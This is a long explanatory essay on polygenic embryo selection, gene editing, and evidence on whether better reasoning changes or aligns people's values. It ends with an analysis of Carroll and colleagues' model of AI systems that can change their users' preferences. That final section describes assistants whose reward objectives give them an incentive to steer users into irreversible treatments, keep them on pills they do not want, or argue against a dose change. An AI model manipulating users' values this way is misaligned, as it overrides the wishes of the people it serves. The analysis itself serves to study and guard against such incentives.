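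Nucleus's arithmetic is sound if its score is as accurate as the company claims. Nucleus says the score accounts for about 19 per cent of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings, and for ten embryos the formula then gives 7.1 points. But the 19 per cent includes an adjustment for the unreliability of the test, a measure of verbal and numerical reasoning from the UK Biobank, a large health study. People's results on such a test vary from one sitting to the next, which makes any score look weaker than it is. Adjusting for this is standard, but it can make a large difference. If the test's reliability were 0.6, for example, the score would account for only about 11 per cent of the differences in actual results.

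Nobody has yet checked such a prediction in adults who were screened as embryos. Visscher and colleagues date the first birth after polygenic screening to after 2018, so the oldest of these children are still in primary school. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, calls the practice experimental and notes that most of the data come from models rather than clinical outcomes.

Scores for personality are much weaker, usually predicting between a fraction of 1 per cent and a few per cent of the differences in traits such as extraversion or neuroticism. Scores for antisocial behaviour alone are also weak, but a broader tendency towards impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour has proved easier to predict. In 2021 Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues combined genetic data on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, risk tolerance, sexual behaviour and the use of alcohol, tobacco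 and cannabis into a score that predicted around 10 per cent of the differences in this tendency. If the score worked equally well among siblings, parents choosing among ten embryos could lower the tendency in their child by about a third of a standard deviation, the same relative shift as the 5 IQ points.

*Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* lists criminality among the traits that scores can offer some insight into, but it is less clear what such a score measures. A score based on convictions would partly predict who gets caught, and it would depend on what the law forbids. Parents could not learn from it whether a child with a low score would refrain from theft out of sympathy, caution or fear.

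A small change in the average can make a larger difference at the extremes. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with people whose IQ is below 70. About a third of them score between 67.5 and 70, so a gain of 2.5 points would bring that third up to 70 or above. The same reasoning applies to temperament. If everyone's self-control rose by 0.11 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average would fall by nearly a quarter. Parents who wanted to avoid a seriously impulsive child might therefore get more from selection than parents who wanted an unusually disciplined one, although most couples would never have had a seriously impulsive child anyway.

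### How much of a person's values do genes explain?

Selection can work only on traits that are heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that goes with genetic differences between them. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary, so a simple estimate doubles the gap between the two correlations:

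heritability ≈ 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

If identical twins' scores on a scale of conservatism had a correlation of 0.6 and fraternal twins' scores had a correlation of 0.4, heritability would be about 40 per cent. Twin studies often give figures of roughly this size for personality traits and broad political ideology. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing found in 2005 that genes mattered a good deal for political attitudes but much less for party identification, which seemed to depend more on upbringing. Heritable dispositions may therefore incline someone towards order or novelty, while her family and country determine what she votes for.

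Twin estimates have well-known weaknesses. If parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the heritability estimate includes some of the effect of that treatment. People also tend to marry those who share their politics, which makes their fraternal twins more alike genetically than the method assumes and the estimate too low. Each estimate also applies only to the population studied. In a country that punished dissent, for example, people would express much the same opinions whatever their genes.

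A heritability of 40 per cent also doesn't mean that anyone can predict 40 per cent of the differences from DNA. Researchers have to find the variants first, and for that they need enormous samples. Karavani and colleagues give an approximate formula for how far a score can get:

R² ≈ h² / (1 + M/(N × h²))

N is the number of people in the study, M is the effective number of independent variants, and h² is only the part of heritability that common variants in such studies can capture. For personality, h² is often nearer 10 per cent than 40. If it is 10 per cent and M is about 60,000, a typical assumption for people of European descent, a study of 100,000 people would yield a score that predicts about 1.4 per cent of the variation in the trait. A study of ten million would raise this to about 9 per cent, close to the ceiling, and the gain from selecting among ten embryos would rise from about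 0.13 to 0.33 standard deviations. But large genetic databases mostly record health, and a score for honesty or loyalty would need millions of people to answer the same well-designed questions about their values.

The effect on a whole society would depend mainly on how many parents took part. If 1 per cent of a generation came from embryos selected for ambition, and each gained 0.11 standard deviations, the generation's average would rise by about a thousandth of a standard deviation. An AI that learned values from that generation's choices could not detect the change. If all parents took part, the average would rise by 0.11 standard deviations, which could still be mistaken for ordinary cultural change.

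### Side effects on other traits

Many variants affect more than one trait, so parents who select for one may change another without meaning to. Karavani and colleagues report that variants associated with higher IQ tend to go with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. In livestock, selecting for growth and yield has led to serious health problems in dairy cattle and broiler chickens.

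The selection formula also gives the size of side effects on other traits. When parents choose the embryo with the highest score for one trait, a second trait changes by E(n)/√2 times its correlation with that score among siblings. Suppose an IQ score had a correlation of 0.1 with ambition. Parents who chose the best of ten embryos for IQ would then also raise their child's ambition by about 0.11 standard deviations, as much as if they had chosen for ambition directly with a score that predicts 1 per cent of the differences in it. The correlation might instead be negative, and then selecting for IQ would tend to make the child less ambitious. Better reasoning might also change a person's values, in addition to any direct influence of the same genes on temperament.

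Side effects on motives are also harder to find than side effects on health, because hospitals record illnesses such as anorexia, but nobody tracks slight declines in people's loyalty to their friends. Unless researchers thought to measure a trait in people with known genomes, a change in it could go unnoticed for a generation.

### Editing and repeated selection

With editing, parents would no longer have to choose among the genetic combinations that chance has produced. Visscher and colleagues modelled editing an embryo's DNA to carry two copies of the protective allele at each of the sites most strongly associated with a disease. Editing ten sites would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent and the risk of schizophrenia from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. Visscher and colleagues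 note that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to change a trait by even one standard deviation through selection.

The largest of these effects depend on rare, powerful protective alleles, and editors may find few that affect desires. Depression, the disease in the model closest to a change in motivation, responded least of the five. Ten edits reduced its lifetime risk only from 15 per cent to 9 per cent. For a trait such as ambition, if each altered copy of a variant added a hundredth of a standard deviation, editors would have to alter about a hundred copies to raise a child's ambition by one standard deviation. Choosing the best of ten embryos, using a score that predicts 1 per cent of the differences in the trait, would have about the same effect as altering eleven copies.

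The model assumes that the variants themselves cause the association, but for most of them nobody knows whether they do. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to pass to children together, so a variant with no effect on a trait can be a marker for a nearby one that affects it. This hardly matters for selection, because the embryo usually inherits both, but editing only the marker would leave the intended trait unchanged and might disturb another. In the model, getting the two most important of the ten edits for heart disease wrong shrank the reduction in risk from 32-fold to less than 10-fold.

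Scientists would also need to make dozens or hundreds of precise changes in one embryo without damaging the DNA elsewhere, and to know how those changes act in combinations that no living person carries. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of causal variants for common diseases might become technically possible in about 30 years, though they call its practicality highly uncertain. They add that people with radically different bodies and minds "may develop very different values".

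Repeated selection might get almost as far without any editing. A laboratory would choose the best embryo, grow eggs or sperm from its stem cells, combine them with those of another selected embryo, and choose again. Each round would replace a human generation but could take months instead of decades. If every round of choosing the best of ten embryos added the same 0.34 standard deviations as the first, ten rounds would add 3.4, or about 50 IQ points. A single round with a hundred embryos would add 0.56. Repeated rounds add more because each cross combines favourable variants from two selected embryos, while a single round can only choose among mixtures of one couple's genes.

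Plant breeding suggests that useful genetic variation would last a long time. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) cites a maize breeding experiment, the longest-running of its kind, in which selection for oil content still makes progress with no apparent loss of variation. But the maize breeders could grow and measure each generation before choosing the next. A laboratory that bred embryos could select only by score, and the score would become less accurate with every round as the reshuffling of DNA separated markers from the variants they stood for. Any side effects would also build up, and nobody would see them until the first child grew up. Breeding embryos this way would require working human eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Scientists have bred mice from such cells, but no one has announced a human birth from them, and Karavani and colleagues judged in 2019 that the method was not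 close to use in human reproduction.

### What companies sell and what the law allows

Parents in the United States can already pay to have their embryos scored for intelligence. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* names four companies that sell polygenic selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that Herasight screens for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports Nucleus's claim that it can check embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index and intelligence. The advertised traits do not include ambition, kindness or political outlook.

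American regulators have done little to restrict the sale of these scores, but other bodies have objected. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately predict which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Its claim of an average gain and the watchdog's criticism can both be right, because choosing embryos by score can raise the average and still often miss the best embryo, as the height score did in 21 of the 28 families. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was too unproven for clinical use.

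Many other countries allow parents to select embryos only to avoid disease. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) lists Australia, the United Kingdom, Italy, Switzerland and France among them. Karavani and colleagues add that China and Israel did not permit selection for traits either. Such rules would block selection for IQ or ambition but may be harder to apply to temperament where it borders on illness. For example, a couple might select against depression on medical grounds and have a child who is also more cheerful than most people.

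The law is much stricter about editing than about selection. Making a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States (NPR, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026) and in Britain. In China, He Jiankui spent three years in prison after announcing in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls to protect them from HIV. The future child cannot consent to either selection or editing, but an editing error would affect a child who might otherwise have been healthy, and that child's descendants could inherit the error.

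Several companies are preparing for the law to change. Origin Genomics, in New York, is testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos that carry serious inherited disorders, and Preventive, in San Francisco, is doing similar work. Both say their aim is to prevent disease, but some people around the field also want to enhance children. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, where about 100 people, including investors, scientists and would-be parents, discussed engineering children to be smarter, stronger and more resilient. The venue is a major gathering place for the rationalists, a community that also worries about the risks of AI. Some rationalists hope that more intelligent humans would handle those risks better.

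## Does better reasoning change people's values, and does it bring them closer together?

Suppose the ambitious woman takes a drug that improves her reasoning but doesn't directly change her desires. She may find better ways to get ahead and keep the same aims, in which case her assistant's alignment target would stay the same. But she may also think harder about why she admires striving and stop admiring it, which would change the target. Coherent extrapolated volition needs a single answer to the question of what people would want under better conditions. There would be one if everyone who reasoned that well came to share her new values, but many if better reasoners came to hold different values.

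Discussions of enhancement often assume that people's goals stay the same. *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement* (Carter and Pritchard, 2019) gives a basic reason in favour of enhancement, which is that people who function better can better achieve the goals they have adopted. That may be true of most uses of a better memory, but a better reasoner might adopt different goals.

### Truth, desire and agreement

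Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. If people can discover these truths by thinking, better reasoners should make fewer moral mistakes and agree more often, as better mathematicians do about proofs. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as everyone else does, except that he is indifferent to his pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. The man has no false beliefs about what agony is like, yet Parfit thought his preference irrational. A realist can expect him to give it up once he thinks clearly about whether the day of the week is a reason to care less about pain.

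On Hume's view, reasoning serves desire, but it can still change much of what people want. For example, someone who wants a promotion only because she thinks it will make her happy may drop the wish when she learns that it won't. Reasoning can also expose a conflict between two desires and force her to choose. But what she wants for its own sake will survive unless it conflicts with something she wants more. Two perfect reasoners would therefore agree only as far as their basic desires overlap. That might be quite far, since nearly everyone wants company, safety and healthy children. But someone with unusual basic desires might keep them however well he reasoned, like Derek Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday.

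Agreement or disagreement alone would not settle the dispute between realists and followers of Hume. If people still disagreed, realists could say that some moral truths are too hard to find, or that clever people are good at defending their mistakes. Followers of Hume can explain agreement by shared biology or the advantages of getting along. In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith took a position between the two, arguing that moral reasons exist only if fully rational people would converge on the same desires, whatever desires they started with. He expected that they would.

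### Intelligence and political attitudes

Nobody has substantially raised people's intelligence and then studied whether and how their values changed. Researchers instead compare people who already differ in intelligence, and most often ask them about politics. Political attitudes are an imperfect guide to values because they also depend on factual beliefs. Two people who both want to help the poor may disagree about a minimum wage because they expect it to have different effects.

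More intelligent people tend to be less authoritarian, meaning less inclined to value obedience, tradition and harsh punishment. A 2015 meta-analysis by Emma Onraet and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between intelligence and authoritarianism, compared with −0.13 for conservatism. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (Jedinger and Burger, 2021) combined 20 results covering 46,426 people and found a very small positive correlation, 0.07, between cognitive ability and economic conservatism.

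These correlations might only reflect upbringing, because parents who raise clever children may also raise liberal ones. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared siblings in more than 300 Minnesota families, many of them adoptive. The siblings took IQ tests at about age 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32. A sibling who had scored 15 IQ points higher was on average 0.35 standard deviations less authoritarian and 0.28 more socially liberal. On a combined scale that also covered equality and economics, the higher-scoring sibling was 0.26 standard deviations further left. After adjusting for education and income, the difference was still 0.23, although this estimate was less certain.

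Edwards and colleagues also used polygenic scores for cognitive performance. Once they control for the parents' scores, the remaining differences in people's scores come from chance, not upbringing. This method gave an effect of 0.54 on the combined scale, about twice the estimate from IQ tests. But it had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30, and small studies like this tend to reach statistical significance when they overestimate the effect. The researchers think their genetic estimates are probably too large.

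Siblings also differ in their genes, and a gene that raises intelligence might separately make someone less authoritarian. Comparing identical twins avoids this problem. *Reconsidering the Relationship Between Intelligence and Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Ruks, Kandler and colleagues, 2026) measured the IQ of 6,144 German twins and their attitudes four years later. Across the whole sample, more intelligent people were less authoritarian and less supportive of group hierarchy. But comparisons within identical pairs showed that these links were substantially inflated. Shared genes partly explained the link with authoritarianism, and family environment explained most of the inflation in the link with support for group hierarchy.

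The German result is the better guide to the effects of a drug that improved reasoning, because such a drug would not change a person's genes or childhood. It suggests that the drug would change political values less than the ordinary correlations imply. Embryo selection is different because it has side effects on other traits. In the Minnesota families, a polygenic score for cognitive performance one standard deviation higher was associated with political views about 0.15 standard deviations further left. At that rate, parents who chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos would shift their child's expected politics left by about 0.16 standard deviations, from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, though the true shift is probably smaller.

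### Moving without converging

None of these correlations shows that better reasoners agree with each other. If an enhancement made everyone slightly less authoritarian, the average would fall and people could remain exactly as far apart as before. Differences in intelligence also account for little of the present disagreement. If r is the correlation between intelligence and an attitude, and the relationship is a straight line, the spread of attitudes among people of equal intelligence is:

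remaining spread = original spread × √(1 − r²)

Authoritarianism has a correlation of −0.30 with intelligence. Even if intelligence caused the whole correlation, raising everyone to the same level of intelligence would reduce the spread of authoritarian attitudes by only about 5 per cent.

On economic questions, better reasoning may push people apart. Petrova (2026), in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left*, describes a study by the political scientist Rafael Ahlskog of Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958. Ahlskog compared each twin's polygenic score for cognitive performance with their answers to twelve questions on matters such as tax, welfare and regulation. On average the score made no difference. But the twin with the higher score tended to be further left if the family was poorer, and further right if it was affluent.

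Ahlskog's explanation is that cleverer people are better at working out which policies serve their class. Both classes want to be well off, but better reasoning leads them to opposite conclusions about redistribution, as Hume's view predicts for people with competing interests. On social questions such as immigration and animal rights, however, higher scores went with less conservative views in both classes, though there was no sign that the gap between the classes closed. Sweden's politics in those decades revolved around class, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

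*Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (2021) found a similar pattern for political knowledge. Among Minnesota twins, social and political conservatism was 74 per cent heritable in the best-informed fifth but only 29 per cent in the less informed half. People who know little about politics may answer almost at random or adopt the views of people around them, while those who know more seem to hold opinions that fit their inherited dispositions more closely. If so, informing people would make their differences easier to see and could help an AI learn what each of them wants, but it would not make them want the same things. However, the study measured political knowledge, and people can know many political facts without reasoning well about policy.

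### Patience and cooperation

Intelligent people also tend to be more patient. A 2008 meta-analysis by Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray found a correlation of about −0.23 between intelligence and the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. More intelligent people may care more about their future, which would be a difference in values, or they may be better at comparing the two rewards and keeping the later one in mind.

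An experiment by Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) separates these explanations more clearly. Volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, a player earned more by betraying the other, whatever the other did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both betrayed. The researchers grouped people who scored higher on a reasoning test separately from those who scored lower. Both sets of groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over many games, the high scorers came to cooperate nearly all the time, while cooperation among the low scorers declined.

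The high scorers were not necessarily kinder. When the researchers made each game likely to end sooner, so that players had less to lose from retaliation, cooperation was low in both the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. People who valued cooperation for its own sake would have had less reason to stop cooperating. Most of the difference in the longer games therefore seems to come from high scorers seeing that cooperation earned more money, while their desire for money stayed the same. An AI that observed only the longer games might conclude that intelligence makes people more generous.

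### Do able reasoners polarise over facts?

Extrapolation usually begins by giving people more accurate beliefs. That would do little to bring them closer together if clever people mainly used their ability to defend what they already think. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017), is the best-known evidence that they do. Participants had to interpret a table of invented results, from a study of either a skin cream or a gun ban, in which the obvious interpretation was wrong.

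*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The table favours gun control, because crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with it and 84 per cent of those without it, but a hasty reader who compares only 223 with 107 will conclude that gun control increases crime. In Kahan's experiment, people who were good with numbers did much better than others when the table was about skin cream. When it was about guns, they did better only if the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were the most polarised.

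Later studies mostly failed to find this. By 2023, one independent team had replicated the result in Australia, six papers had failed to replicate it, and three had reported mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested 1,114 people on tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Kahan's group replied that such studies lacked properly representative American samples. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed that objection by testing 2,355 Americans from a representative panel, twice as many as in the original study, on five contested topics.

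In this larger experiment, people were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their political side. But numerate people were more accurate than others by almost the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, partisan bias was if anything weaker among numerate people, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

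Given its size and design, this experiment deserves more weight than the original. Better reasoning seems to bring both sides closer to the facts, at least when the facts are presented in a small table. But it did not narrow the 9.3-point gap, so partisans who gain the same amount of skill would keep the same bias. Even if both sides read the table the same way, they could still disagree about how to weigh lives saved against the freedom to own a gun.

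### Discussion and long practice in ethics

People can also reason better when they have time, information and discussion with people who disagree. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issues in moderated groups, and survey them again. James Fishkin and colleagues brought about 500 American voters together in Texas for one such poll in 2019. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to return legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent. Democrats became less supportive of some of their own side's most expensive proposals. The two groups moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most.

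Who people reason with may affect their values as much as how well they reason. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in separate groups, liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs. Both sides' views became more extreme, and the gap between the cities grew. If enhanced people mostly talked to others like themselves, better reasoning might not prevent this polarization.

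Deliberation can also produce a more limited kind of agreement. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that participants in deliberative polls became more likely to rank the options along a common line, such as from least to most public spending, though they could still prefer different points on it. When everyone ranks options that way, majority voting avoids cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. People might therefore reach a stable decision even if they never come to share values.

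Moral philosophers have spent years practising the kind of reasoning that is supposed to improve values, and they still disagree. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third of professional philosophers favoured each of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and about a quarter rejected moral realism. Their training does not free them from simple distortions either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman showed philosophers pairs of dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, and whether to push someone in front of it. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. A 2015 follow-up found the same among ethics specialists, even after the researchers asked them to reflect before answering.

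Reflection seems to change some moral opinions. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60 per cent of ethicists thought it was wrong to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much lower than the 45 per cent of the other professors who had. People who already care about animals may be drawn to ethics, so the survey cannot show that reasoning changed the ethicists' minds.

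In a randomised experiment, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group thought it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Meat also fell from 52 to 45 per cent of the meat group's campus meal purchases, while the charity group's purchases did not change. An argument can evidently change both a moral judgement and a habit. But the students may have been applying a dislike of cruelty they already had, and most of the meat group still did not think eating factory-farmed meat was wrong.

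### Far outside the human range

An earlier calculation suggested that ten rounds of embryo selection might in theory add about 50 IQ points. If the sibling difference found in Minnesota continued in a straight line, that would move people's politics about 0.9 standard deviations to the left. There is no good reason to believe it would, because the estimate comes from people within the ordinary range of intelligence, and the effect could level off or reverse beyond it. The effect also may not hold in other countries. Over 90 per cent of the variation between earlier results on intelligence and politics reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, and these may include differences between societies.

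Some causes of the link between intelligence and people's views might also disappear if everyone were enhanced. Edwards and colleagues point out that intelligent people may be better at spotting and supporting prestigious beliefs. A student at a liberal university might gain from that ability because others lack it. If everyone had it, the prestigious beliefs might be quite different. Because intelligent people may support beliefs for their prestige, their current views are poor evidence of what is right.

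Enhanced people would face choices that nobody faces today, and their values may differ most on those choices. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a forum post, argues that a Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours similarly, but would build very different worlds with unlimited power. On this argument, everyday agreement depends on practical limits, and people will agree less the further they extrapolate beyond those limits. One reply to the post is that people could compromise on a joint plan, as they increasingly have in history. That is plausible, but a compromise depends on what each side can offer or threaten, and people can accept one without changing their values.

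A better test would need people whose basic desires still differ after they learn the relevant facts. For example, researchers could recruit some people who want their own nation to do better than others and some who want all nations to do equally well. They would give half of each group a treatment that greatly improved reasoning, keep the groups from influencing each other, and privately ask everyone about their values for years. No existing drug improves reasoning enough for this.

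If the treated nationalists and the treated egalitarians reached the same view, even when it went against their interests, that would be evidence for realism. The evidence would be stronger if this also happened in very different cultures and no desire shared by both groups could explain it. The result would favour Hume if each treated group became more consistent but the two stayed as far apart as before, and researchers could predict a person's final values from her original desires. Any agreement they reached would then depend on their original desires, so anyone who changed those desires beforehand could change what the best reasoners agreed on.

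## What does an AI that learns human values do when those values can be modified?

An AI that learns what people want may also be able to change what they want. Whether it has an incentive to do so depends largely on whose evaluation its training rewards. If the ambitious woman's assistant is scored on her satisfaction at each moment and plans far enough ahead, its best plan may be to take her to the clinic. If it is scored on what she wanted on the first day, it will leave her desires alone, but it may keep serving that first wish after she has found good reasons to drop it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such scoring rules and found that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that it often rules out useful help.

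### A model in which the AI can change its user

The standard model of an AI's task is the Markov decision process. The AI observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward that depends on what happens. The rule that sets the reward never changes. The dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues lets it change, and has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world, such as what is in the woman's calendar.
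- Θ, her possible evaluative states. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects how she judges outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A, the actions the AI can take.
- T, a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next θ, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- R_θ, a separate reward function for each θ, which scores what happens as the woman would score it in that evaluative state.

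The transition rule accounts for enhancement, because an action such as booking a clinic appointment can change θ. Each θ also assigns scores to periods when the woman has a different θ. Before treatment, for example, she can score a year of treated contentment, and afterwards she can score the years she spent striving.

The model does not separate urges from goals or principles. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from her in her present state. So a drug that weakens hunger and one that changes her idea of right and wrong would both appear as a change in θ, unless the learning technique could distinguish them.

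A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy, or plan of action, is best according to every θ that the user could reach. The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. At first, he scores each exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Exposure turns him into a believer, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Before exposure, Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he comes to believe it, but as a believer he wants it always to do so, even if he stops believing. The AI could therefore know all these scores perfectly and still not know which of Bob's preferences to follow.

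### Ten periods with the ambitious woman

The ambitious woman's situation is ambiguous in the same way. In an example with invented numbers, she values each period of striving at 5 and each period of rest at 2 if untreated, but striving at 1 and rest at 9 if treated. The treatment is irreversible and takes up the first period. Her untreated self values that period at −10, and her treated self values it at 0. If the assistant leaves her alone, she strives in every period.

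| Who does the scoring, over ten periods | Treatment, then rest | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Her self at each moment | −10 + (9 × 9) = 71 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Her initial self | −10 + (9 × 2) = 8 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Her final self | 0 + (9 × 9) = 81 | 10 × 5 = 50 |

An assistant that adds up her satisfaction over time will have her treated, and so will one that asks for her verdict at the end. An assistant that scores everything by her initial wishes will leave her untreated. Having her treated and then making her strive anyway would raise the score from 8, but only to 35.

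The result also depends on the number of periods. Scoring each period by the values she holds then gives 17 for treatment and 20 for leaving her alone over four periods. Over five, it gives 26 and 25, and the advantage of treatment grows by 4 with every further period. So an assistant might respect her ambition if it plans a month ahead but take her to the clinic if it plans a year ahead.

### Planning ahead makes treatment pay

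Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers situations with finitely many states and no chance events, in which the AI can irreversibly switch the user from her original set of evaluations to another. Suppose the AI can achieve a higher long-run average reward after the switch, as the changed user scores it, than it can without the switch, as the original user scores it. Then, over a long enough horizon, every plan that maximises the user's satisfaction at each moment includes the switch.

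The original user's objection cannot prevent this, because it counts only once. In the example, the treatment period lowers her total by 15 points, the −10 plus the 5 she would otherwise have enjoyed. Each later period gains 4 points, so four more periods make up the loss. If she hated the idea a hundred times as much and scored it at −1,000, treatment would still give a higher total once 253 periods were counted. If each period is a week, that is less than five years.

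The theorem assumes that the scores of the woman's treated and untreated selves are on the same scale. If her treated self's numbers were half as large, she would value rest at 4.5, less than the 5 her untreated self gives to striving, and treatment would never be worthwhile. A learner that sees only her choices couldn't tell which numbers are right, because it can mistake more reliable choices for stronger feelings. If the treatment also made her choose more reliably, the learner might give her treated self extra weight.

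Even with a common scale, maximizing total satisfaction can go against the preferences of every version of the user. Carroll and colleagues construct a case that could describe a mood-lifting pill. Off the pill, a woman scores a period without it at 5 and a period with it at 0. On the pill, she scores both options 20 points higher, at 25 and 20. In both states, she would rather not take it. But over ten periods, her total is 180 if she always takes it (0 in the first period, then 20 in each of the other nine) and 50 if she never does, so an assistant that maximizes her total satisfaction will keep her on it.

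Designers could try to prevent such plans by shortening the horizon. That would protect the ambitious woman, because her treatment is unpleasant at first and rewarding later, but it would not protect someone from a treatment that is pleasant at first and harmful later. Carroll and colleagues compare this to clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

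It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender may choose only one video at a time, but base each choice on the predicted length of the whole viewing session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions become accurate, it will end up behaving the same way as a system trained to plan ahead.

### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

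Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in which evaluations they count and how much influence they let the AI have. The third column below applies them to the invented numbers, assuming the woman would never have been treated without the AI.

| Objective | What counts | The ambitious woman | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her evaluation at each moment | Treated | Rewards turning people into users who are easier to satisfy |
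| Final reward | Her last evaluation, applied to everything that happened | Treated | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Her first evaluation, applied to everything that happens | Left alone | Can lock in early wishes or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The evaluations she would have had without the AI | Left alone | Gives up on helping her change for the better, and can still push her into changes she regrets |
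| Constrained real-time reward | Her evaluation at each moment, but the AI must not alter how her evaluations develop | Left alone | Forbids welcome changes and often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her present evaluation of the next step only | Left alone | Still rewards quick temptations, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation chosen as the correct one, as in coherent extrapolated volition | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make the choice, and following it can move her away from it |
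| ParetoUD | All the evaluations she could reach, none of which may rank the AI's plan below inaction | Left alone | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to influence people. In the example, the assistant could make the woman rest for nine periods while she still longed to strive, then have her treated in the tenth. Her final self would value each period of rest at 9, for a score of 81, the same as if she had been treated at the start and enjoyed all nine.

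Initial reward looks safer, but how safe it is depends on when the AI learned the user's values. An assistant that first learned the bookkeeper's values while his Parkinson's drug had him betting every day would have an incentive to argue against a lower dose, because he would gamble less if he stopped wanting to. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the assistant might not help, since the bookkeeper, while still on the drug, would confirm that he wants to keep betting.

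Initial reward can also lead someone away from his initial wishes. An AI that served Derek's first ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then give every further step a score of −10.

The objective with a privileged reward poses a problem for anyone who hopes to align AI with wiser or better people. Suppose designers decide that the treated woman judges correctly. By her treated self's standard, the assistant does better if it skips the treatment and makes her rest for all ten periods. That scores 90, because each period of rest is worth 9 by that standard, while a period spent on treatment would be worth nothing. The woman never changes, and she values those ten periods at 20 instead of the 50 she would have had from striving. An AI that adopts an improved person's values therefore need not help anyone become that person, or even improve its present user's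 life by her own standards.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). It first rules out any plan that some reachable self considers worse than having no AI. From the remaining plans, it picks one that cannot be improved for one self without making it worse for another. ParetoUD does not always lead to inaction. In one example, Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, but all the selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either. Semaglutide treatment for the invented drinker who wanted to lose her craving would probably pass too, since she approves of it both before and after.

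The ambitious woman does not pass, because her untreated self can get at most 50, from striving throughout, and would count any treatment or enforced rest as a loss. The rule counts every self that the AI could bring about, including those the user never becomes, and any one of them can block the AI's help by disliking it. Enhancement would make such deadlocks more common, since each new drug that can produce a new outlook adds another possible self.

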